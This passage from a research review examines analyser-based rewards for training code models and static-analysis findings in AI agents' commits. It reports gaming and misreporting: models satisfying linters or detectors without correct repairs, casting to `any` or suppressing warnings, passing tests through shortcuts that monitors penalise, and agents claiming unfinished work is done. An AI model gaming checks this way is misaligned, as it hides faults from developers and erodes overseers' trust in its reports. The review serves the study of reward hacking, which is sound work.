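| Model | Quality, without → with quality reward | Correctness, without → with quality reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
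| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

Quality rose for all three models (Qwen, Llama and OLMo), but it was measured with the same library that supplied the reward. Correctness, measured by tests, rose clearly for Qwen, hardly changed for Llama and fell by 29% for OLMo. The paper concludes that quality improved without any loss of correctness, but this is true only of Qwen and Llama.

OLMo was the smallest and weakest of the three models. Its drop in correctness fits the worked example, in which the reward most strongly encourages clean but failing programs when a model rarely writes clean programs that work. But with only one such model, the drop could also be due to chance or something peculiar to OLMo. REAL's smallest model gained correctness under its combined reward, so weak models do not always become less correct.

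To check for reward hacking, Robeyns and Aitchison showed people pairs of solutions to the same problem, one from each version of Qwen, and asked them to choose the higher-quality solution. The order was random, and the judges did not know which model wrote which. They preferred the quality-trained model's solution in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%).

The judges' preference is strong evidence against the crudest kinds of reward hacking. If Qwen had learned to write stubs or scatter suppression markers through its code, the judges would probably have noticed and chosen the other version. Their preference also shows that people, and not only the analysers, could detect the improvement.

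The judges' preference is weaker evidence that the code would be easier to maintain. In the paper's example, the preferred style leaves out an unused import, declares the types and handles an empty list at the start. A reader can see all of this at a glance, and the analysers check for the first two, so the judges and the analysers may have responded to the same surface features. Nobody had to change the code or find a bug in it, and a reader choosing between two snippets can easily miss a security flaw.

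The quality-trained Qwen also solved more problems, so the judges may sometimes have preferred a program because it worked. Comparing only pairs in which both programs passed their tests would separate the effect of quality from that of correctness. A test on OLMo's output would also have been useful, because only OLMo's code became less correct as it gained quality.

### Rewards for tasks that models rarely solve

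When nearly all of a model's programs fail their tests, an analyser might still provide a training signal. Ouyang and colleagues tried this by training two diffusion language models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, with Pylint. These models fill in a whole program over several passes instead of writing it from beginning to end.

Each training run used a single reward. The table compares four of them by the percentage of benchmark problems solved. A problem counted as solved only if three separate programs all passed its tests.

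| Reward | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Any code at all | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |
| Valid syntax | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |
| Pylint score | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |

DiffuCoder scored 13 percentage points higher on HumanEval after training on Pylint's score than after training on tests. But rewarding it for producing any code at all, however bad, was enough to gain 11 of those points. Pylint's rules can therefore account for at most the other 2 points, or about three of HumanEval's 164 problems.

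On LiveCodeBench, Dream-Coder solved only half as many problems with the Pylint reward as with the reward for any code. The reward for valid syntax is stricter than the reward for any code and looser than the Pylint reward, yet DiffuCoder did worse with it than with either of the others. This odd order suggests that much of the variation has little to do with what each reward measures. The study does show that a model can train on Pylint's score alone without its correctness collapsing, and each training sample took about 9% less time because training didn't require running tests. The models were evaluated with tests, so the study does not establish whether their code became easier to maintain.

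Sijwali and Saha ran what they describe as a pilot experiment, using a reward that combined partial credit for running code with a penalty for Bandit findings. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder and tested each variant on 20 problems. The best variant wrote valid Python for 12 problems, compared with 9 for the model before reinforcement learning. That variant passed at least one test on only one problem, and the others passed no tests.

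Bandit reported no issues in any program from any variant, so every program received the full 0.4 for security. The average total reward was 0.40 or 0.41. If Bandit also reported nothing during training, its penalty cannot have taught the models anything.

A clean Bandit report also means little when the program is not valid Python. For one variant, 17 of the 20 programs had syntax errors, but all 20 counted as clean. The same pattern appears in the paper's larger comparison of untrained models, where 83.4% of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's programs were valid and 96.3% were clean, compared with 20.2% and 99.7% for StarCoder2-7B.

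Sijwali and Saha also counted risky patterns with a simple text search, and that count rose in the best variant. They attribute the rise to longer and more varied programs, which is plausible because a text search is crude. Still, the count was the only security measure in the study that could distinguish the variants, and it was worse for the best one.

### A lint reward at ByteDance

Companies have trained much larger models on analyser rewards. In *BitsAI-Fix*, Li, Long and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, uses to repair findings from linters (analysers that check for common mistakes and poor style). They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 20,000 samples of Go code, covering 198 kinds of finding.

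A patch earned 0.3 if the code compiled, and 0.7 more if the linter no longer reported the finding. It lost 0.1 for each badly formatted or unnecessary edit. On 2,271 test samples, the share of patches that compiled and cleared the finding rose from 53.8% before training to 84.7% afterwards. Fine-tuning on examples had reached only 65.5%.

This measure has the same weakness as REAL's, because it checks exactly what the model was rewarded for. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model tends to produce changes that satisfy the compiler and the linter rather than correct repairs. The compiler check was also partly artificial, because a language model had written imitations of outside libraries so that each sample could compile without the rest of its project.

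To fix this, they collected repairs that developers had accepted. For about 4,000 of the samples, the 0.7 in the reward depended on how closely the patch resembled the developer's change, not on the linter's output. This bases the reward on what a person considered a good repair, but it penalises different repairs that are just as good.

Senior engineers also judged real repairs during several weeks of retraining on this feedback, and the share they considered correct rose from 73.7% to 84.8%. The tool shows developers a patch only after a new scan confirms that the finding is gone, so most of the 15% to 26% of repairs they considered incorrect had presumably satisfied the linter. The engineers worked for the company that built the tool, but their judgement did not depend on the linter.

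The model also sometimes changed code unrelated to the finding. In one patch, it resolved a linter warning that a number might be too large for its type, but it also reworded error messages and added return statements elsewhere, and the developer rejected the patch. A reward for clearing the finding does not discourage such edits. The penalty for unnecessary edits reduced the share of patches with too many edits from 7.6% to 1.7% without lowering the share that cleared the finding.

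### A learned model in place of the analyser

Analysers cover a limited set of flaws, some are too slow for training, and many need code that compiles. For these reasons, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, replaced the analyser with a language model that judges whether code is vulnerable. They started with Qwen3-8B, used examples written by GPT-4.1 to teach it to reason about vulnerabilities, and then rewarded it for correct verdicts.

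On four collections of vulnerable and safe code, the judge averaged 59% precision and 81% recall. So about two in five of its warnings were wrong, a rate no better than that of many analysers. It did better than GPT-4.1 overall, and the researchers report that it was faster and more accurate than the analysers they tried.

The judge had an easier job than an analyser because the researchers told it which type of flaw to look for. They had written 24,000 programming tasks, each likely to lead to one type of flaw. A program that avoided SQL injection but let visitors read private files could therefore earn full marks on an injection task.

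Their reward included no tests, since writing tests for so many tasks would have been expensive. To keep the model from writing empty programs, they compared each program with the one the model had written before training. A program earned points if it was at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original, and lost points if it was much shorter or longer. Structural similarity to the original increased the reward for security.

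Under these rules, a program with the original length and a structural similarity of 0.8 earns 7.6 points if the judge considers it safe. An unsafe program of the same length earns 2, and an empty program, which the judge would have to call safe, earns −3. The formula therefore doesn't reward the shortcut that REAL's early models found, but it also discourages secure solutions that differ greatly from the original.

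Wu and colleagues tested three trained models on benchmarks that have their own security checks. The table shows results on one of them, CWEval, which uses unit tests to measure whether programs work correctly. The last column is the functional score when every insecure program counts as zero.

| Model | Secure, before → after | Functional score, before → after | Functional score of secure programs |
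|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 23.5% → 24.4% | 42.5% → 44.9% | 19.0% → 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 32.8% → 42.0% | 59.1% → 56.5% | 30.4% → 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 33.6% → 38.7% | 60.2% → 56.1% | 32.9% → 34.3% |

Security improved for all three models, though by only one task for CodeLlama. Both Qwen models scored somewhat lower on functionality. On the second benchmark, CyberSecEval, the combined score rose by 3 to 5 points for every model, but a language model judged whether the programs on this benchmark performed the required task. The paper's headline improvement of about 10% is relative to the starting score. For the 7B Qwen model, the average score across the two benchmarks rose from 32.5% to 35.8%.

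These gains are much smaller than REAL's, as one would expect if part of REAL's improvement came from learning what the detector flags. But the studies used different tasks and rewards, so the comparison is only suggestive. Earlier training methods did worse on Wu and colleagues' benchmarks. After training with ProSec, one of these methods, CodeLlama's secure share on CyberSecEval rose from 64% to 77%, but its functional score fell from 36% to 14%.

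The researchers also removed parts of the reward one at a time. The share of secure programs fell by 6 points without the security judge. Removing structural similarity lowered the functional score by 5.6 points but slightly raised the combined score, because more programs were secure. Comparing a program's structure with an earlier version is evidently a useful but imperfect substitute for testing it.

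### Designing rewards that resist gaming

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers, advises against weighted sums like those of REAL and of Robeyns and Aitchison, in which another score can make up for failed tests. It also recommends reporting how closely the reward tracks the real goal and watching for the two to diverge during training. For analyser rewards, this would mean running a second, independent security check on samples throughout training. The survey also recommends testing how much the results depend on the weights, because fixed weights are common and authors rarely explain how they made the different scores comparable.

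*SLMFix* (2025) changes the weights in its reward during training. It trains a small model to repair programs in specialised languages, and the reward combines a validator's verdict with similarity to a correct program. Passing the validator counts for more while most programs in a batch fail it, and the weight shifts towards similarity as more pass. This suits what Yao and colleagues saw on SafeSQL, where the model satisfied the detector first and learned the right logic later. However, the method needs a correct program for every task, and a program with similar text may still behave differently.

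The Qwen team at Alibaba compared several other ways to reward coding agents in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). For web pages, they first used a language model that read the source code and looked at screenshots. The models they were training learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. The team then used a judge that clicked buttons and filled in forms in a real browser. Code length stayed stable with this judge, and the models did better on held-out tasks. Neither judge was a static analyser, but like one, the first could not observe what the code did when somebody used it.

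Tests do not fully solve the problem either. On three benchmarks of real software repairs, 28.6% of the agent's attempts passed the tests using a suspicious shortcut, such as finding the original repair online. The team added a monitor that searched the record of the agent's actions for such shortcuts and reduced the reward when it found one. The share of attempts that passed with a shortcut then fell to 0.6%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

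The monitor that imposed the penalties also classified attempts as honest or not, so these results have the same weakness as REAL's quality scores. An agent that learned a shortcut the monitor did not detect would be counted as honest. The team tried to reduce this risk by having another agent search for new shortcuts after each stage of training. The share of all attempts that passed the tests, whether honest or not, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, as one would expect if the agent had given up shortcuts that worked.

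Gating an analyser reward on tests therefore works only if the model cannot look up or alter the tests. This is easy to arrange in small, self-contained tasks, but an agent with access to a whole project and the internet has many more ways around the tests.

### Which checks each study used

The strongest check on an analyser reward is one that was not used in training. A second analyser with different rules can show whether a model has only learned to satisfy the first, although both may miss the same problems. Human judges can notice odd or pointless code that neither analysers nor tests would catch.

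The easiest check would be to count suppression markers and uses of `Any` before and after training. None of the studies reports such a count, so silenced findings could account for a small part of the improvement. In the table, "not applicable" means the reward did not come from a tool with standard markers.

| Study | Held-out analyser | Independent oracle | Human judges | Count of suppression markers |
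|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steenhoek and colleagues | No | No | No | Not applicable |
| Yao and colleagues | No | Tests of function, but not of security | No | None reported |
| Robeyns and Aitchison | No | Tests of function | Yes, 159 comparisons for one model | None reported |
| Ouyang and colleagues | No | Tests of function | No | None reported |
| Sijwali and Saha | Only a simple text search | Tests of function, on 20 problems | No | None reported |
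| Li and colleagues | No | Engineers' verdicts on real repairs | Yes, the same engineers | None reported |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes, the benchmarks' own security checks | Tests of function on CWEval | No | Not applicable |

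## What coding agents do in real repositories

Companies that sell coding agents rarely publish their training rewards, so outsiders cannot use the reward formula to work out which shortcuts the training favours. But they can examine the code that agents now openly contribute to thousands of public projects.

### Findings before and after each commit

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 302,579 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin in 6,299 public GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars each. The researchers identified a tool's commits by the traces it leaves in Git, such as its account name or a line listing it as co-author. They checked 100 commits by hand, and the attribution was right for all 99 that they could still verify.

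The researchers ran analysers on the files changed in each commit, both before and after the commit. They used Pylint for Python, ESLint for JavaScript and TypeScript, and Semgrep for security. If the same rule and message appeared in both versions at about the same line, they treated the finding as old. They counted a finding as introduced if it appeared only in the later version and on a line the commit had changed, and as fixed if it appeared only in the earlier version.

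| Type of finding | Introduced | Share of findings | Commits that introduced any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 |
| All | 484,366 | 100% | 27,677 |

The analysers reported no new findings in about 91% of the commits. The others averaged 17.5 findings each, so a fairly small number of large or careless commits may dominate the totals. This concentration matters most for correctness findings, which all came from about 0.5% of the commits. Over 80% of those findings were uses of an undefined name.

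The share of code smells is close to the 90% to 93% that Sabra and colleagues found in benchmark programs. The similarity may be due more to the analysers than to the models, since most of the analysers' rules detect untidy code. Two of the researchers checked 99 findings by hand and judged 86% of them real. They sampled only flagged code, so the check measures precision but not recall.

The most common finding, with 41,374 cases, was overly broad error handling. In ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote a block that catches and ignores any error that occurs while loading a data file. If the file is damaged, the program continues without reporting the damage. A count of "code smells" puts this block in the same category as an unused variable.

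Gemini had the highest share of commits with a finding (14.8%), and Claude had the most findings per commit on average (1.95), so this ranking of tools also depends on the measure. Liu and colleagues did not adjust for commit size, and they point out that developers use the tools for different work. They also had no human baseline, because people often use AI without leaving a trace in Git and so they could not assemble a set of commits known to be purely human. The study therefore cannot show whether agents introduce more findings than people do.

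### Fixed, deleted or still there

Liu and colleagues also found that the agents' commits removed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than they introduced. The agents introduced more correctness and security findings than they removed, with a ratio of about 1.5 to 1 for security.

Not all of these removals are repairs, because the method also counts a fix when an agent deletes the feature that contains a flaw or adds a suppression marker. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a controlled study of agents that repair violations of a project's rules, examines how often they remove a defect by deleting the feature around it. It also found that agents reviewing a change with no defect usually edited the code, so some of the fixes counted in real projects may be unnecessary edits.

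The method also counts some findings as fixed that it never counted as introduced. Suppose an agent rewrites part of a file and drops a function that the rest of the file still calls. Those calls are now errors, but they are on lines the agent did not change, so the method doesn't count them. If a later commit by an agent restores the function, the same errors count as fixed. This favours the agents, but they still introduced more correctness findings than they removed.

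Of the 464,900 introduced findings that the researchers could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still in the latest version of the repository. The survival rate was similar for findings less than three months old (21.3%) and those more than nine months old (22.8%), so most findings that disappear seem to do so early. Not every disappearance is a repair, because the method also counts a finding as gone if somebody deletes or rewrites the file. It also included commits on side branches, some of which may never have reached the main version. In the hand-checked sample, the method was right about survival 85% of the time.

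Individual cases suggest that more harmful defects are not always fixed sooner. In Stirling-PDF, a maintainer removed an unused variable one day after Claude added it, in a commit whose title mentions a linting error. In firecrawl, a tool for extracting data from websites, Devin wrote code that passed an undefined variable, `cache`, so the function crashed whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed it after 42 days. One possible reason is that an automatic check flagged the unused variable, while nobody noticed the undefined one until someone encountered the crash.

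Survival figures also depend heavily on how researchers measure them. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 pull requests (proposed changes that maintainers can accept or reject). They compared agents and humans under 88 combinations of reasonable measurement choices.

When the researchers treated each line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories showed that people or agents changed Devin's code sooner than human code. Only 3 did when the researchers accounted for lines in the same repository tending to change together. The 22.7% figure has the same problem, because findings from one large commit can easily disappear together.

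Rahman and colleagues got more consistent results for agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly Copilot. These agents' code tended to stay unchanged for longer than human code. A static-analysis finding may remain in such code because nobody has had a reason to edit the file, so its presence is weak evidence that developers considered it harmless.

### Severity in merged bug fixes

Liu and colleagues did not report severities, but Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy did in *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), for a narrower set of changes. They ran SonarQube on the code before and after 1,210 merged pull requests in which an agent fixed a bug in a Python project. The pull requests came from AIDev, a public collection that Rahman and colleagues also used.

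About 16% of these pull requests introduced at least one finding. Of the 1,190 findings, 1,059 were code smells, 83 were security hotspots and 48 were bugs. SonarQube rated 41 of the 48 bugs as blockers and half of the code smells as critical.

The critical code smells are less serious than their rating suggests. The rule that agents broke most often, 212 times, forbids repeating the same piece of text. SonarQube must have rated it critical here, because Claude Code broke it 22 times and only the critical group of its code smells has that many findings. In the Apache projects, the corresponding Java rule was rated minor, so a difference in severity profiles between the two languages would come partly from the ratings.

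The blocker bugs look more serious. Nearly half of all the bugs (23) were calls with the wrong number of arguments, which make a Python program fail when it reaches them. Sixteen of the 23 came from Claude Code, which contributed only 15 of the pull requests, so one or two bad changes could account for most of them. The maintainers had accepted all of this code as bug fixes.

Cursor's total has the same weakness, because one of its 40 pull requests produced 233 of its 331 findings. When Cynthia and colleagues divided the findings by the number of changed lines, they found no significant difference between the agents. They had no human baseline either.

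### Casting away a type error

An agent that wants an error message to disappear has an easy way to do it in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types. The compiler checks the types and then removes them, so they have no effect when the program runs. A shop might have this code:

```typescript
interface Order { total: number }

function addShipping(order: Order): number {
  return order.total + 5;
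}

const form = { total: "100" };
addShipping(form);
```

The customer's order total arrives from a web form as text. The compiler rejects the last line because `addShipping` needs a number. An agent can remove the error by changing that line to `addShipping(form as any)`, because `any` turns off type checking for a value, as `Any` does in mypy. JavaScript then joins the text and the shipping charge end to end, so the total becomes "1005" instead of 105. The function still declares that it returns a number, so the compiler reports no error when other code uses the result. Converting the text first, with `addShipping({ total: Number(form.total) })`, fixes the bug.

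Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, counted how often agents and people add `any`. They also started from AIDev, then selected pull requests that changed types in TypeScript code, first with text patterns and then with GPT-4o.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 545 | 269 |
| Average additions of `any` | 2.16 | 0.24 |
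| Different advanced type features used, on average | 5.50 to 6.74, depending on the agent | 2.66 |
| Accepted | 45.8% | 25.3% |
| Rejected | 42.6% | 2.6% |
| Neither | 11.6% | 72.1% |

Agents added `any` nine times as often. They also made more use of two other ways to override the compiler: type assertions, which declare that a value has a certain type, and non-null assertions, written as an exclamation mark, which declare that a value is not missing. Neither makes the program check that the claim is true.

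A minority of pull requests that add many uses of `any` probably accounts for much of the ninefold difference. The averages differ by 1.92, which Lee and colleagues report as 0.32 standard deviations, so the standard deviation must be about 6, almost three times the agents' average. The study also counted additions per pull request without adjusting for length. Agents used more of every advanced feature, including those that make code safer, as one would expect if their changes were larger or dealt with more complicated types.

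The agents also differed from one another. Copilot removed `any` more often than it added it, while Cursor added it about 2.5 times as often as it removed it. Some uses of `any` are legitimate, for example when a program receives data whose structure isn't known in advance. Lee and colleagues did not check how many of the additions hid a fault.

The acceptance rates do not establish that reviewers are more lenient with agents. Lee and colleagues describe the agents' acceptance rate as 1.8 times the human rate, which suggests that reviewers let unsafe code through, but most of the human pull requests were neither accepted nor rejected, perhaps because they were still open. Among those with a decision, maintainers accepted about 91% of the human pull requests and 52% of the agents'. This comparison is also limited, because only about 75 human pull requests had a decision and, as Lee and colleagues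 acknowledge, the two groups may have worked on different tasks.

### Why people suppress warnings

People suppressed analyser warnings long before agents did. In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) searched 1,425 open-source Java projects that used FindBugs or SpotBugs, looking for suppression annotations in the code and configuration files that list warnings to ignore. They found configuration files in 168 projects and annotations in 91, including 20 projects that used both, so about 17% of the projects suppressed warnings in at least one of these ways. Most of the suppressed warnings were suppressed no more than about three times per million lines of code.

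Two of the researchers then read samples of the suppressions and the code around them to work out the reasons.

| Reason for the suppression | Configuration files (368) | Annotations (340) |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misidentified the pattern | 5% | 4% |
| The pattern was there, but the tool's assumption about it was wrong | 40% | 34% |
| The code was part of a test or benchmark | 7% | 16% |
| The code was outside the scope of the analysis, such as generated files | 21% | 11% |
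| A real problem, easy to fix | 14% | 28% |
| A real problem that needed major changes | 13% | 6% |

The researchers count only the cases in the top row as false positives and conclude that these are a minor reason for suppressions. This definition is narrow because it leaves out other warnings that most programmers would call false alarms, such as one that says a class lacks a method for comparing objects when the class compares them in a way that doesn't need it. With such cases included, false alarms explain 45% of the suppressions in configuration files and 38% of those in annotations.

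About a third of the annotations hid a real problem, and most of these problems would have been easy to fix. Some of these suppressions may still have been sensible if the developer had more urgent work. The researchers inferred the reasons from the code without asking the developers, but agreed with each other on 91% of the annotations before discussing them.

In 2025 and 2026, nobody seems to have published a count of the suppression markers that agents add to real projects. Lee and colleagues' figures on `any` come closest. Joos and colleagues' agent adds `NOSONAR` because it is instructed to, so its markers don't show what agents do unprompted. Liu and colleagues' method could be used for such a count, since it compares each changed file before and after the commit. Until someone does the count, nobody knows whether agents suppress warnings more often than people do, or for worse reasons.

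### One error message, two repairs

One developer's account shows how a shortcut can arise without a marker or a cast. In *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, Doernenburg (2026) describes adding GitLab support to CCMenu, a Mac program that displays the status of automated software builds. The program already supported GitHub, a competing service. Both services accept requests with or without a token, a piece of text that identifies the user.

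CCMenu is written in Swift, whose type system distinguishes text that must be present (`String`) from text that may be absent (`String?`). The agent wrote functions that required a token, although the GitHub versions it was copying made the token optional. The compiler found no errors. In the next step, the agent passed a token that might be absent to one of these functions, and the compiler reported an error.

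Doernenburg pasted the error message into Windsurf, a coding tool running Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5. The agent changed the call to pass an empty string whenever the token was missing. This compiled and more or less worked, but the program now had two ways to represent a missing token, and every other call to these functions needed the same change. The proper fix was to add one question mark to each function's declaration, which would have made the token optional again.

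Both repairs satisfy the compiler, but they differ in terms of what the types meant to the program's maintainers. An analyser could flag empty text used in place of a missing value, but that substitution is right in many programs, such as when a form displays a name that the user has not filled in.

Doernenburg reports further problems of this kind. The agent proposed a cache the program did not need, wrote complicated logic for a situation that cannot occur in GitLab, and rebuilt URLs in several places instead of calling the existing functions. Some of this duplicate code lacked an option he used for testing. He calls his account an anecdote. He also found that Claude Code with the later model Sonnet 4.5 wrote better code and needed less correction.

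### Which complaints a rule could detect

In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. The same share often saw over-engineered solutions, and 39% often saw output that was plausible but incorrect. Most were still positive about agents, and 83% said that agents reduced their workload.

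*Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) categorises the risks that practitioners described. It lists 33 reports of rework, 20 of incorrect or fabricated code and 8 of problems with tests, along with duplication, inconsistency and unsafe code. The table compares these risks with what the default rules of common analysers can detect.

| Complaint | What common rules can detect | What they miss |
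|---|---|---|
| Missing or broken parts in "finished" work | Empty functions, leftover "TODO" comments | A requirement that the agent never started on |
| Over-engineering | High complexity, unused code | A tidy cache that the program does not need |
| Plausible but incorrect output | Undefined names, mismatched types | A wrong calculation |
| Fabricated functions | Calls to functions that do not exist, if the tool can read the library | An existing function that does something else |
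| Duplication | Blocks of nearly identical text | The same logic in different words |
| Inconsistency with coding standards | Standards that somebody has written as rules | Unwritten conventions, such as how a project marks a missing token |
| Unsafe code | Known dangerous patterns | A page that shows one customer's data to another |
| Missing or weak tests | Little, without a separate tool that measures coverage | A test that checks the wrong result |

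Rework is not in the table because it is a burden on the developer, not a property of the code. Most rows have entries in both columns, so a single label such as "incorrect code" is not enough to tell whether an analyser would help.

For the most frequent complaints, the part that static analysis can detect is also what an agent could remove most easily. For example, deleting a "TODO" comment lowers the number of findings but leaves the work undone. Developers who read the code later then have one less clue that something is missing.

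### Why the code does not reveal the cause

An agent might write `as any` because training rewarded it, even if the reward didn't involve an analyser. TypeScript projects often fail to build if they have type errors, so a reward based only on tests could favour a cast that lets the program run.

The agent might also be imitating people. Models learn from human code, which contains casts, empty default values and suppressed warnings, including many that hide real problems. The ninefold difference in the use of `any` doesn't rule this out, because the human pull requests in AIDev come from fairly popular projects with reviewers. A model may also have learned from hurried scripts and beginners' exercises, where people are probably less careful about types.

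The agent might instead have been doing what the user asked. Doernenburg gave Windsurf an error message and no other instruction, and the agent made the message go away. Many projects also accept a change only if the linter reports no problems. An agent with this information could silence a false alarm to get its change accepted, even if training never rewarded it for doing so. Lee and colleagues did not study the effect of users' instructions about type safety.

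Git does not record which explanation is right. It stores the finished change but usually not the conversation with the agent, the errors the agent met or the repairs it abandoned. If an agent silences a finding before committing, the analyzer does not report it in the committed file, so comparing results from before and after the commit will miss the shortcut. The tool's name does not identify the model either, because Windsurf was running a model from another company, and Liu and colleagues group all versions of a tool under one name.

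Experiments could separate the explanations. A researcher could give an agent the same type errors under two instructions, one to make the message disappear and one to repair the cause, and count the casts under each. A large difference would show that instructions matter. Separating training from imitation would require running the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same tasks and instructions. The companies that train the agents could do this now, and outsiders could do it for any model whose developer releases both versions.
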